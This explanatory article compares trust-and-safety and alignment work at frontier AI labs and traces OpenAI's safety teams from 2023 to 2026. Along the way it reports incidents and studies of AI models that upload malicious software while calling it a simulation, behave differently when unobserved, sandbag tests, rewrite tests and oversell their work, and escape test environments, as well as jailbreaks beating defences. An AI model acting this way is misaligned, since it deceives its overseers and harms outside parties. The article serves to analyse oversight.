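# How frontier AI labs divide work between trust-and-safety teams and alignment teams

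## What trust-and-safety teams and alignment teams do

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the most capable level. They employ two kinds of safety staff. Trust-and-safety staff try to stop people from using the company's products to do harm. Alignment researchers study whether the model itself does what its developers intended. Both groups call their work "AI safety", which is one reason outsiders mix them up.

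Trust and safety is a profession that formed at internet platforms. Its members write rules for users, detect violations and enforce the rules. The Trust & Safety Professional Association traces its founding to a 2018 conference on content moderation. Its *What We Do* describes the people it serves as those who develop and enforce the policies that define acceptable behaviour and content online. At an AI company, trust-and-safety staff deal with users' conversations with a chatbot as well as posts and uploads.

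Alignment researchers work on making models pursue intended aims and on detecting when they do not. Anthropic splits its alignment team's work into two parts. Training work covers methods, environments and datasets meant to make its model, Claude, helpful, harmless and honest. Evaluation and oversight work includes testing whether Claude stays honest across a broad range of circumstances.

### Misuse and misalignment

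Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model for a bad purpose. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims, or behaving in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), separates the two by who has the bad intent. In misuse "the user is an adversary", and in misalignment "the AI is an adversary". The paper draws the line there because defences against bad people differ a good deal from defences against bad models.

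Alex Stamos, who teaches trust and safety at Stanford, makes nearly the same distinction. In *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) separates harm caused by a human using AI as a tool from harm caused by the AI system itself. He also places misuse in the present and alignment problems years to decades away. That timeline now looks wrong, because in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests.

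A misaligned model need not have a secret plan, so "adversary" is a strong word for it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that when an early version of the model broke rules and hid it, Anthropic thought the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The two categories also overlap in places. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company.

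The most important practical difference between the teams is what they can assume about the evidence. A trust-and-safety team assumes the adversary is a user, and it can usually recognise a violation, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe, by reading it. Influence operations are harder to detect because each message can look innocent, and only the pattern across an account reveals the violation. Even then, the team can read the messages and has no reason to suspect that its own model is hiding what the user did.

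An alignment team has to consider that the model itself may be the problem, and that it may behave well only when someone is watching. OpenAI calls one version of this "sandbagging," where a model responds to safety or capability tests in a way that differs significantly from how it performs under real conditions.

Asking the model does not settle the matter either, as Anthropic found when it investigated its own incidents. In one, a misconfigured exercise gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet, and the model uploaded malicious software to a public code repository while writing in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic at first reported that the models seemed to believe this. Its September 2026 paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, withdrew that reading and said the company should not have made such strong claims based solely on what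 Claude said it believed. When questioned later, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

### The shared toolkit

Both jobs involve a few of the same techniques. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and repeat the process as they collect new ratings. In Anthropic's variant, another AI does much of the rating, using a written list of principles.

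Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that break a content policy. Developers can use the same rating method for this, with raters preferring refusals so that the model learns to refuse. But raters can only reward what they can see. They would reward the model that Shah and colleagues describe, for example, whose confident answers hold up to human scrutiny even though the model has the information to tell that they are wrong.

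A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as allowed and not allowed. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. Trust-and-safety teams can use probes as another way to detect dangerous conversations. Probes may also help alignment teams catch a model whose internal activity doesn't match what it says, though experiments are needed to determine how well this works.

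Safeguards are the policies, classifiers, monitoring and enforcement around a deployed model. Anthropic also calls the organisation that runs them Safeguards. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, also applies it to filtering a model's training data and testing its capabilities before release.

### A user asks for help with a weapon

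According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's Safeguards team designs the usage policy and brings in outside experts, on terrorism for instance, to test it with difficult prompts. The policy forbids using Claude to help make biological weapons, for example.

A second rule binds the company instead of the user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to having protections in place before it releases a model that crosses certain thresholds. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's name for testing whether new models could cause severe harm and setting the protections they need. In biology, a model crosses the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did.

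Detection happens in layers. The model may refuse a request. If it does not, classifiers run alongside the conversation, and at Anthropic they can trigger extra instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from responding. Staff then review the account and can issue a warning or close it. Detection uses data familiar to platform investigators: live traffic, summaries of an account's activity, unusual spikes in usage, and posts on hacker forums.

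Safeguards succeed when a would-be attacker gets nothing useful and a biology student with an innocent question still gets an answer. Anthropic wants classifiers that can process trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) without using too much computing power or blocking too much harmless content. Stopping attackers is hard. A common check is to have a "red team" attack the system before real attackers do. Shah and colleagues point out that a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers, so they give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. Stamos cites a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's protections. Attacks that adapted to the defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Preventing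 a violation is therefore much harder than recognising one, though everyone involved agrees on what a failure looks like.

People above these teams decide whether to stop a launch. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that watches OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

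### A model falsifies its test results

Suppose a user gives a broken program to a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs by itself, and asks it to make the tests pass. The agent fails to fix the program, rewrites the test file so that every test passes, and reports success.

A usage policy doesn't help when the user has asked for nothing forbidden. The closest thing to a rule is the document in which a lab sets out how its models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Somebody still has to turn a principle like "be honest about your work" into a test that gives consistent results. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions, shows how much work that takes. The study defines an agent as "overselling" if a reasonable user, reading only its messages, would think the work more complete or better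 verified than the record supports. A language model drafted the detailed rubric, and the researchers revised it by hand. A second model applied the rubric to the sessions, and a third produced counterarguments to each "severe" verdict.

The judge checks each claim the agent made against the record. For example, if the agent said "all tests pass" and the record contains no matching test run, the claim is unsupported. Severe overselling turned up in 1.8% of sessions in the study's public dataset. That figure depends on the rubric and on the record containing the evidence, so it would not include subtler falsification that left no trace.

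Another way to catch the behaviour is to hide some of the tests. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, the agent can view and edit every file it works with, including the tests. The researchers remove a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. Code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspicious, though an ordinary bug can produce the same result.

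For serious cases, alignment researchers want data that a content moderator would rarely need. In its incident investigation, Anthropic read the models' reasoning, questioned them afterwards and examined their internal activity. It also re-ran Mythos 5 from chosen points with the evidence altered. Edits that made it clearer the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

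Success is harder to define here than in the weapon case. A low rate of falsified results in testing is encouraging, but the team wants a low rate when nobody is checking, which it cannot observe directly. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem. Developers could try to fix bad behaviour by using a monitor as a training signal, but Shah and colleagues warn that the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

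The same senior people can stop the launch, but launch may be too late to check for misalignment. Malicious customers get access only when the product ships, while a misaligned model is inside the company from the day it is trained. OpenAI's thresholds reflect this difference. For a model with High biological capability, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before external release. For one with High cybersecurity capability, it also requires protections against misalignment before large-scale use by its own staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

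One falsified test would probably not delay a model's release. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* counts hardcoding test answers as misalignment but leaves it out of the analysis, which concerns autonomous actions that could contribute to catastrophe. Written thresholds are also weaker for misalignment than for misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself. It attaches no such caveat to its tiers for chemical and biological weapons. Someone who wants to delay a model over misalignment therefore has less written policy to cite.

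### Where the two jobs meet

Trust-and-safety and alignment teams interact mostly during training. Anthropic's Safeguards staff and its fine-tuning teams, who shape a model's behaviour after its initial training, discuss what Claude should and should not do. When Safeguards staff flag a problem, one remedy is to update the reward model. The reward model may also reflect judgements about honesty and helpfulness, so a change one team wants can shift behaviour the other team cares about. Raters' judgements can also combine both teams' concerns, because a single choice may require weighing safety against helpfulness.

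The two teams' work overlaps more visibly in classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a testing environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier is the same kind of tool used in content moderation, applied to the model's own behavior.

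Launch review brings the two kinds of evidence back together. Under OpenAI's 2026 framework, one process covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the company does not deploy a model if it judges the remaining risk too high. Labs differ in how they assign staff to this work, and OpenAI has reorganised more than once.

### Crowding out and transfer

Trust-and-safety teams and alignment teams share tools, people and a launch calendar, so they can help or hinder each other. Crowding out happens when product work, including the safeguards a product needs before it can ship, takes compute, staff time or authority that alignment research would otherwise have had. Transfer happens when a method, tool or skill built for one kind of safety work is useful for the other.

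*Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a reasonable argument that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse by technical means will end up doing much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. The methods for monitoring users for misuse look similar to those for monitoring models for misalignment.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, which is easy to believe if alignment means making a model do what its user wants. They do not think alignment inevitably conflicts with preventing misuse, and they suggest that some work, such as making models robust and controlling what they can do, should reduce the danger of people misusing aligned systems.

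Crowding out and transfer are both hard to demonstrate. A lab that doubles its safeguards staff may have taken nothing from alignment research, because the product those staff protect brings in money that can pay for both. Showing crowding out requires some idea of what the alignment researchers would otherwise have had, such as computing power that the company promised them and then gave to a product launch. Transfer can only be shown by trying a tool built for one problem on the other, since a classifier that detects questions about pathogens may be useless for telling whether an agent really ran its tests.

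Trust-and-safety work can take time away from alignment research and still contribute to it. An engineer who spends six months building a probe for weapons questions is not studying deception during that time, even if the probe later turns out to detect deception too.

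## Careers and methods: how content moderation came to AI companies

OpenAI was policing its customers before it had a head of trust and safety. In June 2020 it began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 through an interface that let them build it into other products. Its researchers had been studying misuse since 2018, especially influence operations, which spread misleading political content, but the misuse that occurred was broader. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had by then stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. Staff found some kinds of misuse that they had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies.

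Early on, staff capped the length of generated text because they assumed that propagandists would want long articles, as in earlier influence operations. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk. The company was also slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them, a problem familiar to people who had written rules for social networks.

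The two kinds of safety work were not very separate at this point. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, co-wrote the 2022 post with seven others, and its best example of safety work proving useful came from alignment. Researchers trained the InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions because they wanted to make progress on long-term alignment problems, and developers overwhelmingly preferred those models to plain GPT-3.

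### Recruits from the platforms

Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's profile *Dave Willner*, he then joined the company's original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He left in 2013 and went to Airbnb in 2015 to build its community policy team. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he began working for OpenAI as a consultant, and he later became a fellow at Stanford.

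Several people in senior misuse jobs at Anthropic previously worked on safety at other technology companies. Vinay Rao led teams that built safety systems at Google, Stripe and Airbnb, then worked on detection at YouTube, before becoming Anthropic's head of Safeguards. He has since left for ROOST, which builds open-source tools for safety teams, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*. Jacob Klein worked on countering violent extremism at Google and built the trust-and-safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. His team at Anthropic investigates real misuse and looks for new ways around the company's defences, according to the RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*.

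Colleen Mearn began as an FBI analyst who studied the financing of the militant group al-Shabaab. She later led policy and enforcement for several areas at YouTube, including medical misinformation, and ran trust-and-safety operations at Clubhouse, an audio chat app. She is now head of enforcement and operations for Anthropic's Safeguards, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*. Ryn Linthicum, who has a master's degree in clinical psychology, led mental health policy at TikTok. Linthicum leads a team at Anthropic covering child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*.

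Platforms were also cutting these workers. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies. David Sullivan, who runs the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry body, said in *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025) that former Twitter staff and others had moved to smaller platforms, universities, vendors and AI work. None of the five biographies mentions a layoff, though people rarely put one in a speaker's profile.

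Biographies like these show that experienced people moved and what jobs they took, but not how many colleagues made the same move. Conferences and universities profile people senior enough to invite, which leaves out more junior moderators and analysts. The biographies also don't show whether labs hired these people instead of alignment researchers. No public census of safety staff exists. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives only a rough estimate that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

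The closest available count of people who moved from content moderation to AI companies covers only one platform, Meta, and includes every kind of job. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, The Information found roughly 630 people on LinkedIn who listed OpenAI as their current employer and had previously worked for Meta, equal to about 20% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 staff. Because the figure doesn't separate content moderators from employees such as advertising engineers, it is better evidence that OpenAI was coming to resemble a consumer internet company than it is about safety teams. The former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig has also compared OpenAI to a consumer internet company.

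Labs also hire people with no platform background for this work. In March 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and OpenAI had a similar opening, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered between $245,000 and $285,000.

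Other expertise comes from contractors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, to direct users in crisis to one of 1,600 helplines. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that the startup wants to do the same for people who show signs of violent extremism, with guidance from the Christchurch Call, an anti-extremism initiative. ThroughLine has not set a release date.

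### From written policy to transparency report

Platforms moderate content in a sequence of steps, from writing a policy to publishing figures on how well it worked. The recruits knew these steps well, but OpenAI's own researchers were already using some of them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), whose eight authors do not include Willner, describes how OpenAI built a classifier for its own traffic.

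Markov and colleagues began with a written policy that divided undesired content into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and split the first three by severity. Within hate, for example, the policy treated a call for violence against a group as more severe than a derogatory stereotype, and it allowed quoting a hateful statement to comment on it. Finer categories also reduce disagreement among labellers.

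People then label examples according to the policy. The researchers held regular calibration sessions on cases where outside annotators and internal auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions. Checking the labels took some care because violations are rare. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so an annotator who marked everything harmless would be right 99.96% of the time. So for each category, the auditors checked ten samples that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the classifier rated more likely than not to be violations.

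Because undesired content is rare, the classifier is also hard to train. To start, the researchers had GPT-3 write artificial examples from templates, such as a forum post about a friend's self-harm that never uses the term. Once the classifier worked, they used it to choose which real prompts people should label next. They took some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 50%, where the classifier was least certain. This found up to 22 times more undesired samples.

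The classifier also learned unintended associations. Early versions rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers added 69,000 artificial examples built from templates that applied the same insult to a group of people or to an object, such as a blanket. The classifier's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

The enforcement queue comes next. A classifier gives each message a score, and staff choose the score at which a person reviews it. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of self-harm messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. At OpenAI's rate of self-harm messages, it would correctly flag 360 in a million messages and wrongly flag almost 10,000. Reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless messages, even though the classifier sounds accurate.

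Threat investigators, like those on Klein's team, track the people behind the messages, and their findings are used to update the policy and the classifier. OpenAI's early detection work followed this pattern. Staff found kinds of misuse that they had not anticipated in their first guidelines.

Platforms publish transparency reports, which typically include figures such as the share of viewed content that broke a rule. Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, told Frazier that such figures are a poor guide to harm. Meta could get its hate speech numbers fairly low partly because it had defined hate speech itself. A comment like "Nice sweater" breaks no policy but can be bullying, and the platform can't tell without knowing the history between the two people. He would instead ask users whether anyone had bullied them. Asking users is a sensible way to measure bullying, but it would not work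 for a model that misleads its user, since the user may not know they were misled.

### When the company generates the content

A social network like Facebook hosts what other people write, but an AI company can train the model that writes the replies. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy team, worked on this kind of training and, with nine others, co-wrote *Rule based rewards for language model safety*, a 2024 paper on using rules in training. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) cites that paper, but instead uses reinforcement learning, the family of training methods that includes RLHF, to make models better at moderating content.

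Enforcement changes too. If a user asks an innocent question and the model gives a dangerous answer, banning the user makes no sense, so the company has to change the model or filter its output. Platforms rely on reports from other users to find bad posts, but AI companies mostly lose these reports because only one person sees the conversation, and that person may have asked for the harmful material.

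Testing is also different. In *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI, Willner (2024) singled out red teaming as the part of the work with the least precedent. People evading a social network's rules disguise what they post, but people attacking a chatbot try to get it to break its rules over many turns of conversation, so testers have to do the same.

A bigger change comes when models act as well as write. A moderation classifier trained on text may not flag a polite message from an agent that has just deleted somebody's files. Staff would need to monitor the agent's actions to catch the deletion.

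### Willner's case that alignment depends on sorting

Most of Willner's talk concerned social media. He thinks people are too quick to blame bad moderation on greed or indifference. They assume that Mark Zuckerberg fully controls Facebook, so he must be willing to allow whatever goes wrong there. Willner attributes bad moderation more to companies being bad at sorting content into categories than to the values behind those categories. For example, it was hard to get moderators to consistently tell breastfeeding photos apart from other nudity, even though deciding whether mothers could post them was easy.

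He attributes much of this to human limits. People who make a thousand decisions a day can't consult a hundred-page policy, so policy writers keep it to about five or six pages. Moderators read the rules, then work from a rough version in their heads. The work is boring and often distressing, and people on Airbnb's outsourced teams stayed about nine months on average. Moderators may also understand the same words differently. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, a moderator took down photos of people kissing and holding hands under a rule against sexually explicit material.

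According to Willner, twelve full-time Facebook employees, each with a year's experience, agreed only about 40% of the time when they independently classified child sexual abuse material for a detection database. Conventional classifiers reproduce this inconsistency, he said, because they learn to predict what the human moderators would have decided.

Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4 inside OpenAI, Willner and his colleagues had it reading a written policy and matching his own decisions more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), which Vallone co-wrote, describes the procedure. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same set without seeing their answers. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels and then clarify the policy. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and can then use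 GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI said the method cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

The 40% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement among twelve people and the second measures agreement between a model and one person, on different material. Willner did not say exactly how he calculated the 40%. If he meant that all twelve gave the same answer 40% of the time, each of them may have been quite consistent. Twelve people who each independently gave the standard answer 93% of the time would all do so on only about 42% of items, since $0.93^{12} \approx 0.42$. If he meant that any two of them agreed 40% of the time, they were far less consistent. In OpenAI's own, less favorable comparison, GPT-4 beat lightly trained moderators but not experienced ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content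 moderator*.

Willner argued in an aside that the problems of content moderation are also problems for alignment, at least with current methods. RLHF requires sorting good replies from bad ones, whether a person or an AI rates them, and filters sort prompts and outputs too. His example was an early ChatGPT that wouldn't give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad.

This seems right for much of training. When raters can recognise a dangerous reply by reading it, a clearer policy will help them label such replies consistently, which should give developers a model that refuses the right things more often.

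The argument is much weaker when bad conduct looks fine to the rater. If a coding agent falsely reports that its tests passed, twelve raters who read only its message might all approve, and GPT-4 might agree with them. Agreement is a reasonable goal in moderation because a correct decision, as Willner defined it, is roughly one that follows the written policy. But no policy can establish whether the tests passed, and raters can check this only as long as they can follow the record of what the agent did.

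Willner also doesn't much care whether GPT-4's stated reason for a label reflects real reasoning, as long as it helps him fix the policy. He limited this view to moderation and said he was not dismissing longer-term concerns. Alignment researchers have to care whether a model's explanations reflect its reasoning, as Anthropic learned when it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed during its security incidents.

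Even with perfect sorting, developers don't choose what a model learns from their examples. The sharks may illustrate this better than bad sorting. Raters may never have marked a shark fact as violent, and the model may have drawn too broad a lesson from reasonable labels, as OpenAI's classifier did with "black women." A model that behaved well only under observation would be a more serious case, because its replies in training would all deserve good labels, and the labels wouldn't distinguish it from a model that always behaved well.

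A law professor in Willner's audience argued that applying a rule involves value judgements at every step, so people need a process they accept as legitimate more than a machine that finds the right answer. Willner agreed that values and implementation don't separate cleanly, but maintained that following instructions is partly a technical skill. He also expects better sorting to produce more fights about values, because the content of the rules matters more once companies can enforce them reliably.

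### Two professions that rarely talk

Some people with platform experience think AI developers are ignoring what platforms learned. Vykhrest (2025), who worked on safety at TikTok, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that the trust-and-safety and AI safety communities tend to hold separate conversations. She wants AI companies to build safety in from the start, publish their failures and involve the people a product might harm. She points out that technology companies took years to set up a shared database of digital fingerprints for terrorist content.

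Much of this advice, especially on disclosing incidents, would also help with misalignment. The database would be harder to adapt, because fingerprints work when people upload the same files repeatedly, and a model that cheats on a coding task may do it differently each time. Vykhrest acknowledges that frontier models raise new technical problems, since they "actively generate, decide and act".

François, Péran and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, their report on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco. They found that trust and safety and "Responsible AI" use different terms and classify risk differently, and that organisational, educational and cultural silos keep them from sharing tools. Responsible AI is broader than alignment research and gives a lot of attention to issues like bias and privacy, so this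 is only indirect evidence about alignment teams.

Neither work measures how often people in the two fields talk. There was at least some contact inside the labs. Three of Leike's co-authors on OpenAI's 2022 misuse post also worked on the company's moderation classifier. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which announced the classifier's release to developers, described it as an instance of using AI to help humans supervise AI, which is also a central aim of alignment research. The complaint may apply more to conferences and public debate than to people who share an employer.

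Vallone's career connects trust-and-safety and alignment work more directly. She left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. She had spent three years at OpenAI and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. One move can't establish a trend, but hers is a useful case because of her work at OpenAI.

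For the past year Vallone had led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional over-reliance or mental distress. Some users, including teenagers, had taken their own lives after talking to chatbots, and several families had sued. A chatbot could encourage dependence simply because people rated warm, agreeable replies highly in training, even if the user isn't trying to misuse it and the model has no hidden aims. Preventing that takes someone who can write a policy for conversations with vulnerable people and someone who can work out what the model learned from those ratings.

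## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would try to keep superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) in line with human intent. OpenAI wrote that this was in addition to its existing work on current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation, "addiction and overreliance" and other risks. Emotional over-reliance on chatbots, which Vallone studied in her last year at OpenAI, was therefore a problem for other teams.

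AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) mistakenly described the work on ChatGPT and misuse as part of the new team's job. It also reported Jan Leike's statement that most of the previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, which he led with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Leike had co-written OpenAI's 2022 post on misuse and knew that work well, but the new team's stated subject was models that did not exist yet.

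### Three teams for three kinds of risk

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023 and put Aleksander Madry in charge. In its announcement, OpenAI asked how dangerous frontier models would be if people misused them and what malicious actors might do with a stolen model.

In his December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) described safety work as a spectrum. At one end, the Safety Systems team tried to stop bad people from exploiting OpenAI's products. At the other end, the Superalignment team worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people." The Preparedness team handled the rest, which Madry described as bad people doing bad things with AI.

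Preparedness's job sounds almost identical to that of Safety Systems, except that Preparedness seems to have been meant to look ahead. Madry wanted it to measure how much bad actors could do with AI, forecast how that would change, and work out procedures for containing the danger. The Decoder also sorted the teams by time, from Safety Systems, which dealt with current models, to Preparedness, which evaluated frontier models, to Superalignment, which dealt with possible threats from superintelligence.

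A current model that misbehaves on its own belongs to Superalignment by Madry's account, because the AI is at fault, but to Safety Systems by The Decoder's, because the model is current. This difference hardly mattered in 2023, when models could do little without supervision. It mattered much more by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

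### How Preparedness was supposed to work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for the new Preparedness team to score each frontier model from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. The team would repeat the tests during training, including every time the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

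The team would test two versions of a model, one without protections and one with them. Testers would also train copies of the unprotected version for the specific misuse they were worried about, to see the worst it could do. OpenAI could release a model only if the protected version scored "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that version scored "high" or lower.

OpenAI expected Preparedness to consult Safety Systems, Superalignment and the security and policy research teams, among others, and collect their recommendations for protections. Preparedness was to report monthly to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company.

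In a hypothetical example from the framework, Preparedness finds that a newly trained model is "high" risk for persuasion. The chair of the advisory group accepts the evidence, which blocks the model's release. It also triggers tighter security, because foreign disinformation groups might try to steal the model. Preparedness asks other teams for fixes, leadership approves the plan, and the board chooses not to overrule it. Further tests rate the model "medium" with the fixes in place, so OpenAI can release it.

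Everyone agrees in that example. If they had disagreed, leadership would have decided, and it could do so without consulting the advisory group. OpenAI wrote that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board could reverse a decision afterwards.

Preparedness also tested for some of the things alignment researchers study, including deception, which OpenAI counted under persuasion, and self-copying, which it counted under autonomy. To guard against "critical" risks, OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to start tasks at that risk level unless someone told it to. That evidence would presumably have to come from alignment research, since a test of how well a model can hack would not supply it. The launch process therefore depended on Superalignment making progress.

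### The teams that closed

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike left, and Leike publicly complained that products had taken priority over safety. Klu, a software vendor with an online glossary of AI terms, writes that OpenAI spread the team's research among other groups, including Preparedness.

A news report of court testimony gives a later date for Superalignment's closure. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. At the 2026 trial, his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that both her team and Superalignment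 would close. The earlier date is almost certainly right for Superalignment, because its closure was public in May 2024. Campbell was recalling events from well over a year before, and either she or the reporter may have confused the two closures.

AGI Readiness studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Its members were particularly concerned that a few companies might control most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024 and let its members look for other jobs inside the company. Campbell left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

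OpenAI created a third team, Mission Alignment, in 2024 and had dissolved it by February 2026. Its job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, not to do alignment research. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". He testified that he now thinks about AI's side effects on society, the economy and security, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

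OpenAI could ship a product without any of these three teams. Its own rules did require someone to score the model and someone to build the protections before it shipped, and the teams that did those jobs lasted longer. This fits the idea that product work crowds out research with no launch date. But only three teams closed, and one of them worked on communications. OpenAI also kept a team of alignment researchers after Superalignment closed, so some research without a launch date continued.

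### Preparedness moves inside Safety Systems

The people who ban users have no obvious place on Madry's spectrum or in the framework's list of relevant teams. OpenAI (2025) described them as "platform safety" teams in a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments. These teams wrote the usage policies, monitored how people used the models and how the models behaved, and took enforcement action, then passed what they learned to the "upstream" safety team.

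Platform safety is the part of OpenAI most like a social network's trust-and-safety department. Safety Systems was separate and worked more on the model and its guardrails. Because platform safety staff also monitored the model's behaviour in production, they might have been the first to notice misalignment in a released product, but they were much less likely to notice it in an unreleased model.

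The three-way split had changed by the end of 2025. In December OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness who would build threat models, run capability tests and set risk thresholds. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job was inside the Safety Systems organisation. In 2023 Preparedness had been a separate team that called on Safety Systems for help.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight," according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment for the article on its current approach to aligning AGI.

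### Kolter's count of the safety staff

The best available headcount comes from Zico Kolter, who testified at the Musk trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, as Lopatto and Field reported. Kolter chairs the safety and security committee and sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but not on the board of the for-profit company.

Kolter said that Safety Systems works on guardrails and evaluations, Preparedness handles the framework, and the alignment team helps train models in ways that "align with human values". He added that Vallone's former model policy team develops the Model Spec and that other teams focus on investigations. When asked about the closures of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, he said other teams were doing some of those teams' research.

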